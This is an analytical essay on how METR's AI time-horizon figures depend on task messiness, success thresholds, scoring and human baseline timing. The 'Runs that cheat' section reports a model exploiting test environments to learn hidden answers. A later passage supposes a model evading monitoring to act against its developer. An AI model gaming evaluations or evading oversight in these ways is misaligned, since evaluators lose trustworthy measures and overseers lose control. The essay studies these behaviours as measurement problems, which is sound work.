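Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks in METR's original suite on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether a mistake is irreversible and whether conditions change during the work. The average score was about 3, and no task scored above 8. Models did worse on the messier tasks than length alone would predict, though their results on the messier and the cleaner tasks improved at similar rates. Because the suite has so few very messy tasks, these results are weak evidence about jobs that would score 12 or 15.

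The scoring method also affects results, because automatic tests check only what their author thought to test. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from a trial of experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The agent passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but reviewers found none of its code ready to merge. The usual faults were missing tests, thin documentation and poor formatting.

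The finding also holds, though less strongly, for SWE-bench, a larger set of real problems from open-source projects. A model passes if its repair satisfies the project's tests. According to *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the passing repairs for poor quality or for ignoring the project's conventions.

Rejections on that scale would shorten a horizon a lot. Suppose reviewers reject a quarter of the imaginary model's passing software solutions, whatever the length of the task. Its 50% horizon drops from 12 hours to about five. If they reject 40%, it drops to about 1 hour 36 minutes. If they reject half, the model has no 50% horizon, because its rate of accepted work stays below 50% even on the shortest tasks. Reviewers presumably reject a smaller share of one-minute fixes than of day-long projects, so the real effect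 would be less extreme at the short end. Still, the same model's horizon on the same tasks can be much shorter when success requires work that is good enough to use, rather than work that only passes the tests.

Newer models have not closed this gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two top-ranked models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

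### Work that depends on judgment

Even software written to a low standard can be tested, but nobody can write a test in advance for some parts of research, such as choosing what to study. Newsroom America describes two of the judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

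According to the same article, a likely cause is that developers have improved coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and a program rewards correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly found that the three measures on which progress had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch cautioned that work with less easily checked answers may not have had the same boost.

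Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research by asking which of two was better. The correct answers were the preferences of experienced researchers, who had discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. On the resulting 92 pairs, a human researcher would agree with the answers an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues also kept only pairs on which researchers felt strongly and tended to agree, so it is unknown how models compare with people on more contested proposals.

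Results like these don't convert easily into hours. An expert can compare two proposals in a few minutes, and a comparison that takes longer is not necessarily harder. An evaluator could still include judgment tasks in a suite by giving each a human completion time and a pass mark. If these tasks made up a tenth of the suite at each length and the imaginary model failed them all, its 12-hour horizon would fall to about nine hours. If they made up half, it would again have no 50% horizon. The horizon would therefore depend almost entirely on the share of judgment tasks the evaluator chose.

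### OpenAI's records of its own research

One way to avoid that decision is to take the mix of tasks from a real workplace. OpenAI has begun to do this with the requests its researchers make to coding agents. It described the method in September in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) and published the numbers for October in a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

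According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of delegated tasks in the two-to-four-hour band without human intervention, twice the rate in March. The first two rows below give OpenAI's estimates. The last two give rough horizons, calculated by placing all the tasks in each band at its geometric midpoint and drawing the usual success curve through the two points.

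| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 min | about 2 h 15 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 min | about 16 min |

The 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's records grew by a factor of about 2.6 in seven months. That is a doubling time of five months, close to METR's trend on software, but the horizon itself is far shorter. Recent models reportedly reach a working week on METR's newest suite. If that is their 50% horizon, it is roughly 18 times the figure from OpenAI's records.

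Part of the difference comes from how success is defined. Unlike METR's evaluators, OpenAI's researchers give instructions as people do at work, often incomplete ones, and can step in at any time. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so they would not count towards the 35%. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents "fail 75%" of complex inference coding tasks, but OpenAI estimated that agents succeed without help on 25% of them. The other 75% also includes tasks that an agent finished after a researcher corrected it.

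OpenAI's measurements are also less rigorous than METR's. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded in each session, and excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. That probably removes a lot of open-ended research, where nobody knows for weeks whether an idea was good. The length of each task is an estimate of how long a person would have taken, and is not based on timed attempts. OpenAI changed its method again for the November comparison.

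The largest uncertainty is which tasks researchers delegate. METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and they learn from experience what agents are good at. The effect could be large because success rates vary so much between kinds of work. Between August 1 and mid-October, OpenAI put unassisted success at 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A team that delegated only that coding would have a success rate of 25%. If it started delegating monitoring too, until monitoring made up 39% of its requests, its success rate would rise to 46% with the same agents.

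OpenAI's data suggest that delegation may have shifted towards tasks that agents do well. In September it reported that use of agents had grown in every category of research work since January, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, which had a 79% success rate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also warns that better models and better choices about delegation could both explain the improvement.

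The bias can also go the other way. People who trust an agent more may give it harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of its progress. Individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have become more ambitious. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share who submitted at least one task estimated to take a human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI could settle the question by giving October's agents a fixed sample of March's requests.

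Anthropic measures all of its AI research and development work, including what people still do themselves, so its measure isn't limited to tasks delegated to AI. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and estimates that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings. The estimate is a share of work, so it can't be compared with a success rate or converted into a time horizon.

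### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's November report to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He compares the length of task that agents complete with 80% success inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmarks would predict. For models matched to those in use at each company, he estimates that the benchmark figure is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. His Google figures come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

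The larger number in each ratio is Naam's estimate, not a METR measurement. Naam estimates a model's horizon on METR's tasks from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the past relationship between the index and METR's horizons. The estimate therefore carries the errors of both measures, and for the newest models it extrapolates to index scores above those of any model METR has measured. Horizons grow exponentially with the index, so a small error in the index becomes a large error in hours.

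The size of the gap also depends on which model the companies' figures are compared with. Naam also uses the best model available on September 1, whose 80% horizon he estimates at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. OpenAI's two published bands imply a similar figure, 16 minutes, so his low estimate for OpenAI looks reasonable. But using the leading model instead of matched models makes the gap about four times as large, even though nothing changed inside either company.

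Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that the index may not be the ideal measure. This is a fair criticism of the exact ratios, but even if they were off by a factor of two or three, the gap would still be more than tenfold.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain part of the 133 and the 177, if the leading model in September was Anthropic's. It does little to explain the 33 and the 41, for which Naam matched the models. Naam can't test the idea directly because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and he criticises the company for that.

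The remaining objection, that some real tasks are impossible, is serious. Researchers sometimes ask for an experiment that can't work, or for a repair that needs access the agent doesn't have. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but in a workplace they cap the success rate, and the 80% horizon shrinks sharply as that cap approaches 80%. With a slope of 0.8, if 10% of tasks are impossible at every length, the 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of 2.4. If 19% are impossible, it shrinks by a factor of about 40, enough to produce Naam's entire gap for matched models. The effect would be the same if researchers interrupted a fixed share of tasks for their own reasons, such as a change of plan.

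Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tasks are like this, but a ceiling would explain why the implied 80% horizon in OpenAI's data hardly moved between March and October while the 50% horizon more than doubled. Naam uses growth at 80% success to argue that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than forecast. At 50%, growth in the same records is about as fast as in METR's data.

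Impossible tasks would shorten the 50% horizon much less, by a factor of only 1.8 even if they made up 19% of requests. Correcting for this would reduce the 18-fold gap between METR's newest suite and OpenAI's records to about tenfold. The remaining gap reflects some mixture of vaguer instructions, interventions, wrong estimates of human time, and work that agents find harder than METR's tasks, which OpenAI's published figures don't separate.

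## Fifty percent or eighty percent success

Naam compared models at 80% success, but METR's headline figures are for 50%. METR publishes both, and for recent models the 50% horizon is roughly five to ten times as long as the 80% horizon. A rule that requires safeguards at a forty-hour horizon must therefore also specify the success rate.

### Converting one horizon into the other

The success curve puts a model's odds of completing a task of length t at (h50/t)^β, where β is the slope. Setting these odds to four to one, which is an 80% success rate, and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

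h80 = h50 × (1/4)^(1/β)

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 4^(1/β), so it depends only on the slope, β. With a slope of 2, the 50% horizon is twice as long as the 80% horizon. With a slope of 1 it is four times as long, and with a slope of 0.5 it is sixteen times as long.

GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes is about 5.5 times its 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of 0.8. In a March review of its statistical method, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and other figures in the review imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The ratio is therefore about ten, and the slope 0.6. The comparison is only rough, because METR measured the two models on different versions of the suite and corrected its fitting code in between. Still, a model with a 50% horizon of forty hours would have an 80% horizon of about 7 hours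 20 minutes with GPT-5's slope and just under four hours with Opus 4.6's.

The choice of success threshold also affects when a rule takes effect. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends. If both double every four months, the 80% horizon reaches a given number of hours about ten months after the 50% horizon when the 50% horizon is 5.5 times as long, and more than thirteen months after when it is ten times as long.

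The choice of threshold can also change how models rank. Before GPT-5 came out, xAI's Grok 4 held the record at 50%, with 1 hour 50 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. At 80%, according to tdo, o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the record with 20 minutes. Grok 4 had the flatter curve, so it led on long tasks and trailed on short ones.

METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same two-parameter curve rather than measuring the 80% horizon separately. One of the original paper's authors admitted in a January 2026 note for METR that the 80% figure had been "kind of an afterthought". As a result, the 80% horizon can fall when a model gets better at very long tasks, because the improvement flattens the curve, even if the model does no worse on short tasks.

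### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

The same formula works for any success rate. For 99%, the odds are 99 to one, so the 99% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 99^(1/β). The table extends both models' curves to higher and lower success rates.

| Success rate | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 12 h 30 min | about 124 h |
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 11 h 59 min |
| 80% | 25 min | about 1 h 10 min |
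| 95% | about 3 min 40 s | about 5 min |
| 99% | about 29 s | about 19 s |

Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, did a similar calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's 50% horizon was about an hour, and he also got a 99% horizon of less than a minute. He used this result to help explain why AI had automated so little hour-long work, since many real tasks need a success rate of 95% or more. He was less sure what the right rate is in general, and he noted that there is too little data for a reliable figure at such extreme success rates.

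It is hard to believe that models became less dependable on half-minute tasks while their 50% horizons grew about fivefold, as these numbers literally imply. Opus 4.6 has a shorter 99% horizon than GPT-5 only because its fitted curve is flatter, and a few stray failures on easy tasks can flatten a curve. The resulting error is small at 80% but very large at 99%.

According to METR's January note, measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The number makes sense statistically, because if a model passes 300 independent tasks without a failure, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. METR's TH1.1 suite has 228 tasks in total, with lengths from one second to 30 hours.

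To measure a 99% horizon, METR would also need tasks with almost no faults. If 2% of them had broken scoring, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR would also need many more very short tasks, because models reach 99% only on those. It says such tasks are harder to design and to time reliably. METR expects the true horizon at high success rates to grow much as the 50% and 80% horizons do. That is a reasonable guess, but a rule-maker couldn't use it to work out how long the horizon is at those rates.

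### Comparing models with fallible people

A fixed success rate may also be unfair to the models, because people fail too. Ho notes that METR's baseliners completed nearly all four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on LessWrong, proposes replacing the fixed 50% with human-level reliability, so that the required success rate falls as tasks get longer. Horizons have grown much faster on that measure than on METR's.

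By this standard Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed about half of one-hour tasks, already matched the baseliners at that length. But many baseliners failed for reasons that don't apply to a model. Some lacked the expertise for the task, and others got bored or were interrupted. METR's payment scheme also gave them a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task that paid better. So their success rate is probably well below what a suitable professional would achieve when the work mattered, and a horizon that uses it as the standard overstates how well the models compare with such professionals.

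### Half of the tasks or half of the attempts

Fithian and his co-author, Drew Nguyen, define a model's horizon at a given success rate as the task length at which its average success over all tasks of that length equals that rate. A model that always solves the same half of the tasks of that length therefore has the same 50% horizon as one that solves each of them half the time.

GPT-5's results were consistent across runs on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon and varied on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, six runs on the same task would have agreed only about 3% of the time.

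The pattern holds across the whole data set. Fithian and Nguyen grouped the runs by model and task and found that 83% of the groups were all passes or all failures. METR's curve predicts about 60% if runs are independent. That prediction is far above 3% because most tasks are much shorter or much longer than a given model's horizon, so the outcome is rarely in doubt. Much of a model's unreliability therefore comes from being unable to do certain tasks, rather than from chance variation between runs of the same task.

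This makes retrying less useful than the 50% figure suggests. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, a model would succeed at least once in six attempts 98% of the time. But a model can also average 50% by always solving a third of the tasks, never solving another third and having an even chance on each attempt at the rest. Six attempts raise that model's success rate to only about 66%, because more attempts don't help with the tasks it can't do.

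Testing, however, becomes more useful. If that same model has succeeded at a task once, it will succeed on the next attempt five times out of six. A user who has seen it do a particular job can rely on it far more than the 50% figure implies, provided the next job is really the same.

### Moss's tenfold correction

The most serious criticism of METR's 80% figures is also that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argued that these figures are about ten times too high. He refitted the data with a model in which each task's difficulty depends partly on human time and partly on a random component.

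He distinguishes two 80% horizons. The typical horizon is the task length at which the AI has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a random task of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter, because hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than easy tasks raise it.

For example, suppose a model has an 80% chance, or odds of four to one, of completing a ten-minute task of average difficulty. Suppose also that half of all ten-minute tasks are easier, which multiplies the odds by seven, and half are harder, which divides them by seven. The model then passes 97% of the easier tasks and 36% of the harder ones, for an average of 66%. It would average 80% only on shorter tasks. If its chance on the task of average difficulty were 50%, the same adjustment would give 87.5% and 12.5%,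 which still average 50%.

Moss's estimates for two models show how much this could matter. Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, took the figures in the second row from Moss's chart and thought they were for Claude Opus 4.5.

| | METR's 80% horizon | Moss, average-difficulty task | Moss, random task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 15 min | 21 min | 0.8 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (probably) | 42 min | about 110 min | about 5 min |

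Moss thought that METR was estimating something like the typical horizon when users needed the marginal one. Kwa replied under the post that this couldn't be right, because METR never calculates an average difficulty for tasks of a given length. It fits the curve to every run on every task, so the spread in difficulty is already in the data and flattens the curve. Moss conceded that METR's method didn't estimate the typical horizon, but he didn't accept that it estimated the marginal one either, because METR never explicitly averages over the random differences in difficulty.

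Kwa has the stronger argument. In the ten-minute example, METR's data would show a 66% success rate, not 80%, and METR would fit its curve to that rate. A logistic curve may fit it badly, but it estimates the average success rate on tasks of a given length, which is what Moss wants. The two sides still have very different estimates of roughly the same quantity, five minutes and 42 minutes.

METR's March review allows a more direct check, because one of its alternative fits, a local regression, assumes no overall shape for the curve. It estimates success at each task length from the half of the data closest to that length, giving the nearest tasks the most weight. For Opus 4.6, the review's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 7 minutes with this method, almost the same as the standard curve's 1 hour 10 minutes. If the standard curve overstated the horizon tenfold, the local regression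 should have given a figure nearer seven minutes.

Most of the other fits in the review raise the 80% horizon. With one slope shared by all models, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about 1 hour 36 minutes and its 50% horizon about 8 hours 20 minutes, which reduces the ratio between them from ten to five. For recent models, reasonable alternative fits raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Alexander Barry, the statistician who wrote the review, had also built a statistical model that, like Moss's, allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. He calculated the marginal horizon, as Moss recommends, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the leading models of late 2025.

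Barry guesses that his result differs so much from Moss's because of the tasks that no baseliner completed. The human times for these tasks are estimates, often poor ones. If a task takes two hours but METR estimates 20 minutes, it looks like an unusually hard 20-minute task. Moss's model treats all such errors as real differences in difficulty, which widens the spread and shortens the marginal horizon. Barry calculated his horizons only from tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, so his figures describe success on tasks whose length is better known. Moss agreed that this could explain the difference, and said that estimates of 80% horizons depend heavily on the statistician's prior assumptions.

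The tenfold correction therefore looks wrong for METR's published figures, which are more likely to be too low than too high. Moss's distinction still matters when reading them, because a model with an 80% horizon of one hour doesn't have an 80% chance of success on every one-hour task, and on some it has almost no chance.

### Runs that cheat

All these calculations start from a table of passes and failures, so evaluators must first decide how to score attempts in which a model cheats. In its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) treats a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

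METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software, and warned that the resulting time horizon "depends heavily" on how evaluators detect and treat cheating. OpenAI had to approve the text before METR published it, and the finding is unflattering to the company. METR also believes that the prompts in the agent software can affect how often a model cheats, so changing them might change the same model's time horizon.

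An invented example shows how much the scoring of cheating can change the 50% horizon. On eight-hour tasks, a model solves 40% honestly, cheats on 20% and fails the other 40%. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40%, and a curve with a slope of 0.6 through that one point gives a 50% horizon of about four hours. If the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, the success rate is 50% and the horizon is eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60% and the horizon, with the same slope, is about sixteen hours.

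METR added GPT-5.4 to its chart in April 2026. gentic.news, relaying results that an observer had shared, reported a horizon of about 5.7 hours under METR's standard scoring, which treats cheating as failure. The figure rises to about 13 hours if the cheating runs count as successes. The first figure is far below Opus 4.6's 12 hours, and the second is slightly above it.

METR's standard choice to count cheating as failure is sensible for measuring legitimate work, because a model that steals the answer hasn't done the task. It is less obviously right for a safeguard trigger. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so the standard figure may understate its ability. The standard figure also gives no credit for breaking into hidden test files, which is itself a security skill. Counting every exploit as a success can overstate ability, because some exploits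 are far easier than the task. A cautious rule-maker could ask for both figures and act on the higher one.

Neither figure corrects for undetected cheating. Those runs count as passes under either rule, so a model that hides its exploits well will get a longer horizon than one that cheats just as often but is caught more often.

### Which success rate a threat calls for

METR's 50% success threshold suits measurement because estimates at the middle of the curve depend less on its exact shape than estimates near the ends. But no kind of danger begins at exactly 50%, and the success rate that matters for safety depends on the consequences of failure.

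A low success rate is enough when failures do little harm and successes are easy to recognise. An AI company that uses agents to speed up its own research can run many attempts, keep the ones that work and lose only computing time on the rest. If a model has a 20% chance of success per attempt and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. On GPT-5's curve the 20% horizon is about twelve and a half hours, so the 50% figure of 2 hours 17 minutes would badly understate what such a company could get done.

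That calculation overestimates the model's chance of success if the goal is one particular task, because a model that can't do the task will usually fail all ten times. It works better when any of many different tasks would serve the purpose. A model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and none of the others would still solve about twenty out of a hundred different tasks. This kind of threat can therefore become serious while the model still fails at most of what it tries.

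Relying on retries also requires a quick way to tell success from failure. In its January note, METR warns that a model with twice the horizon might need half as many human interventions, but each would probably take longer because the model's failures are more complicated. A 20% success rate is of little use if an expert has to spend a day checking every result.

A model needs a high success rate when a single visible failure would end the attempt. An example is a model acting against its developer's wishes inside a closely monitored system, where one clumsy step could lead staff to shut it down. If the attempt has ten steps and each has an independent 80% chance of going unnoticed, it succeeds only about 11% of the time. To succeed 80% of the time, the model would need almost 98% on each step. A trigger set at the 50% horizon would therefore take effect long before the model was dependable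 enough to carry out such an attempt.

That reassurance is weaker if someone can rehearse. Models tend to pass or fail the same task consistently, so a person who practises in private may find steps that the model completes every time and build a plan from them. The average success rate on tasks of that length would then understate the danger. The more closely the practice resembles the real situation, the less protection remains.

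A rule-maker could decide which success rate matters for a threat and then convert that requirement into a 50% horizon, which METR can measure better. But the conversion depends on the slope of the fitted curve, and errors in the slope matter more the further the required rate is from 50%. The conversion factors calculated from the slopes of GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 differ about twofold at 80% success and about sixfold at 98%.

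## How human completion times are measured

A rule that specifies a number of hours and a success rate must also specify whose completion times those hours refer to. METR times people on its tasks, so the horizon depends on whom it hires, what it pays them and which of their attempts it counts.

An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor multiplies the time horizon by that factor too. This is because the success curve depends only on h/t, the ratio of the model's horizon to the task's human time. If METR had hired people who worked half as fast, every t would double, and the model's results would fit a curve with the same slope and twice the horizon equally well. The published horizon would double with no change in the model. Errors that affect some tasks more than others are harder to trace because they also change the slope.

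### The timing procedure

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt HCAST, the software tasks that make up most of the suite. These baseliners work in the same computer environment as an AI agent and try to reach a target score. Those in the original study by Kwa and colleagues had about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR records the screen and sound so staff can check for cheating, and it discards attempts with problems such as forbidden use of AI tools. For the original study, people made 558 timed attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 succeeded.

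For the very short SWAA tasks, METR timed its own employees in a web app built for precise timing, because the usual set-up can add tens of seconds to each attempt and some of these tasks take under two seconds. On RE-Bench, baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could, so the eight hours is a time limit rather than a finishing time. They could also use AI tools, which may have raised the human scores that models have to match.

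METR calculates the geometric mean of the successful times for a task by multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If two people need one hour and a third needs eight, the ordinary average is 3 hours 20 minutes, but the geometric mean is two hours, so one very slow attempt has less influence. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts models' success better than the ordinary average does. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that using the ordinary average would lengthen human times by about 25%, and therefore the horizons by roughly as much.

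Many tasks have no usable timing. People typically made about four attempts at each task in TH1.1, according to Fithian and his co-author, but METR had to use an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks (about 66). In the original suite, it was 12% (21 of 169). Since METR timed people on every SWAA task, estimates make up about 41% of the rest of TH1.1, and the share is higher still in TH2. METR's researchers base these estimates on similar tasks with known times and on informal runs by people checking that the task worked.

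The evidence for human completion times is weakest for the longest tasks. METR had timings for only five of the tasks that take at least eight hours. These are probably the RE-Bench tasks, because METR paid baseliners for at most eight hours per task and so is unlikely to have timed anything longer. If so, every human time above eight hours in TH1.1 is an estimate.

### Pay and recruitment

Witkin makes the harshest published criticism of the baseliners in *Against the METR graph*. He reports that 140 engineers made 563 attempts at HCAST tasks, and that METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks. He argues that about three successful attempts per task, by people from one social circle, can't establish how long the task takes humans in general. He also objects that METR paid by the hour, at $50 to $100, which rewarded people for working slowly.

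METR offered two bonuses to counter this. Everyone who succeeded received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all baseliners spent on the task. The fastest person also received their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone who earns $80 an hour would receive $160 for succeeding and another $320 for being fastest. An extra hour of work adds $80 in wages, so it raises their expected earnings unless it lowers their chance of being fastest by more than 25 percentage points. With four baseliners, the average chance of being fastest is only 25%, so Witkin is right that most people would earn more from a single task by slowing down.

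The incentive changes if another task is waiting, because an hour saved on one task earns the same wage on the next, along with a chance of another bonus. METR's contractors were apparently in this position, since some gave up early to move on to other tasks. The pay could therefore have biased the times in either direction. To find out, METR would have to time some of the tasks again under a different pay scheme.

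METR did not comment on Witkin's essay before publication. In its January note, which answers critics in general, METR accepts that its conventions for human times were judgement calls that could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. It adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners. METR considers its choices reasonable and thinks applying them consistently mattered most. The note does not discuss hourly pay.

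### Newcomers and maintainers

To see how much it matters that baseliners are new to each project, Kwa and colleagues took five recent problems from one of METR's own code repositories and compared outside contractors with the staff who maintain the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The paper gives exact times for two of the problems:

| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Extra time |
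|---|---|---|---|
| A missing file stops a plotting program | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min |
| Resampling code fails to update its weights | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min |

The maintainer's solution was ready to use both times, but the contractor's solution to the second problem still needed changes.

Kwa and colleagues also gave the problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models did about as well as METR's success curves would predict from the contractors' times, but worse than they would predict from the maintainers' times. All three models scored zero on the second problem in every run. These results, from only five problems, suggest that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take two hours for someone new to the code.

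*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that METR is therefore measuring the wrong thing. Most programmers know the code they work on, so a forecast of when AI will automate their jobs needs tasks with realistic background and baseliners who already know that background. METR had tried to limit the problem by choosing tasks that need little background. According to the critique, that choice removes an advantage people have over AI in real jobs.

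That is a good reason not to use the time horizon to predict when a company could replace its maintainers. It is a weaker objection to other uses, because the right comparison depends on who would otherwise do the work. Someone breaking into an unfamiliar computer system is also a newcomer, so a safeguard against that threat could reasonably use newcomers' completion times.

The 5- to 18-fold difference between contractor and maintainer times probably doesn't apply to METR's suite, where the tasks need less background. If it did, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. The ratio may also shrink as tasks get longer. On the two problems in the table, the contractor needed an extra 76 and 93 minutes, which looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning the codebase than a constant multiple. An extra hour and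 a half makes a five-minute job nineteen times as long, but a forty-hour job only about 4% longer. Two problems are too few to establish that the extra time is fixed, and large projects surely take longer to learn.

The SWE-bench Verified benchmark offers some support for the idea. Engineers estimated how long each of its repairs would take someone who had already spent a few hours with the code. Kwa and colleagues found that METR's contractors took longer than these estimates, especially on the easiest tasks. When they calculated horizons from the estimates, the doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024's models on METR's own suite. They thought the low estimates for easy tasks could explain part of the difference, because such estimates shorten the horizons of weaker models most.

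Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to fifteen minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin cites this as evidence that METR's times are inflated. He is probably right about short tasks, and a horizon of a few minutes, such as GPT-4's, partly reflects how long people take to read instructions.

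### Failed attempts

METR leaves failed attempts out of its human completion times for two reasons. It would need many more attempts at each task to estimate how people's chance of success rises with the time they spend, and many of the failures had causes that don't apply to AI.

Leaving out failures makes the measured human time too short if slower people are more likely to give up. Suppose four people would need 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours for a task, but anyone still working after six hours gives up. METR would record only the first two times, whose geometric mean is 2 hours 50 minutes. The geometric mean of all four is 5 hours 40 minutes. The bias is worst on long tasks, where the human success rate is often below 50%. Kwa and colleagues suspected their times for those tasks were too short.

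Survival analysis, a technique from medical statistics, can make use of the failures. It treats a person who gives up after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six hours. METR accepts in its January note that this would lengthen the human times. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in November 2026 and found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. That would raise a 12-hour horizon to between 15 and 18 hours.

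Whether METR should make this correction depends on why people failed. If the person who needed 16 hours was a competent professional, the recorded time is misleadingly short. If that person was a security specialist struggling with a machine-learning task, the faster times are a better guide to what a suitable professional would need. METR believes many people failed because the task was outside their specialty, in which case the full 28% to 47% correction would be too large.

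Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for AI models. They expected a 50% horizon of around eight hours, because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, but the result was about 1.5 hours. Taken literally, this would mean GPT-5, at 2 hours 17 minutes, had overtaken skilled professionals, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon eight times as long as theirs.

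That comparison is unfair to the professionals because many of them gave up. The low figure is more useful as a warning about the human times on long tasks. Most attempts at tasks longer than about 1.5 hours failed, so those times come from the minority who finished.

The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares models with the baseliners' own success curve, which can produce strange results like the one in its title, a horizon of more than 800,000 years. The baseliners' success rate presumably falls so fast with task length that the model's curve hardly ever drops below it. The post's author agreed that METR needs better human baselines and that the horizons are quite sensitive to them. With a stronger baseline, though, the projected date for AI reaching human level moved only from early to late 2026.

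### Random errors in the human times

People who succeed at the same task can take very different amounts of time. In its March review, METR estimated that 80% of times from single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. It calculated the first figure from tasks that several people had completed, and the second from tasks that an expert had estimated before baseliners completed them.

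Averaging several attempts reduces the error. With four successes, METR's figures imply that 80% of the geometric means would be within a factor of about 1.65. Estimated times don't have this advantage. METR could also check its estimates only on tasks that people later completed. Many of the tasks for which it still relies on estimates were never completed under timed conditions, so the errors there may well be larger.

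Random errors in human completion times shorten the 80% horizon. GPT-5's curve, with a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of 0.8, gives the model an 80% chance of passing a 25-minute task. If half the tasks labelled 25 minutes really took 100 minutes and the other half took about six, GPT-5 would pass 56% of the longer tasks and 92% of the shorter ones, an average of 74%. The average falls because GPT-5 already passes most 25-minute tasks, so it gains less on the shorter tasks than it loses on the longer ones. METR would therefore find 80% success only at a shorter labelled length.

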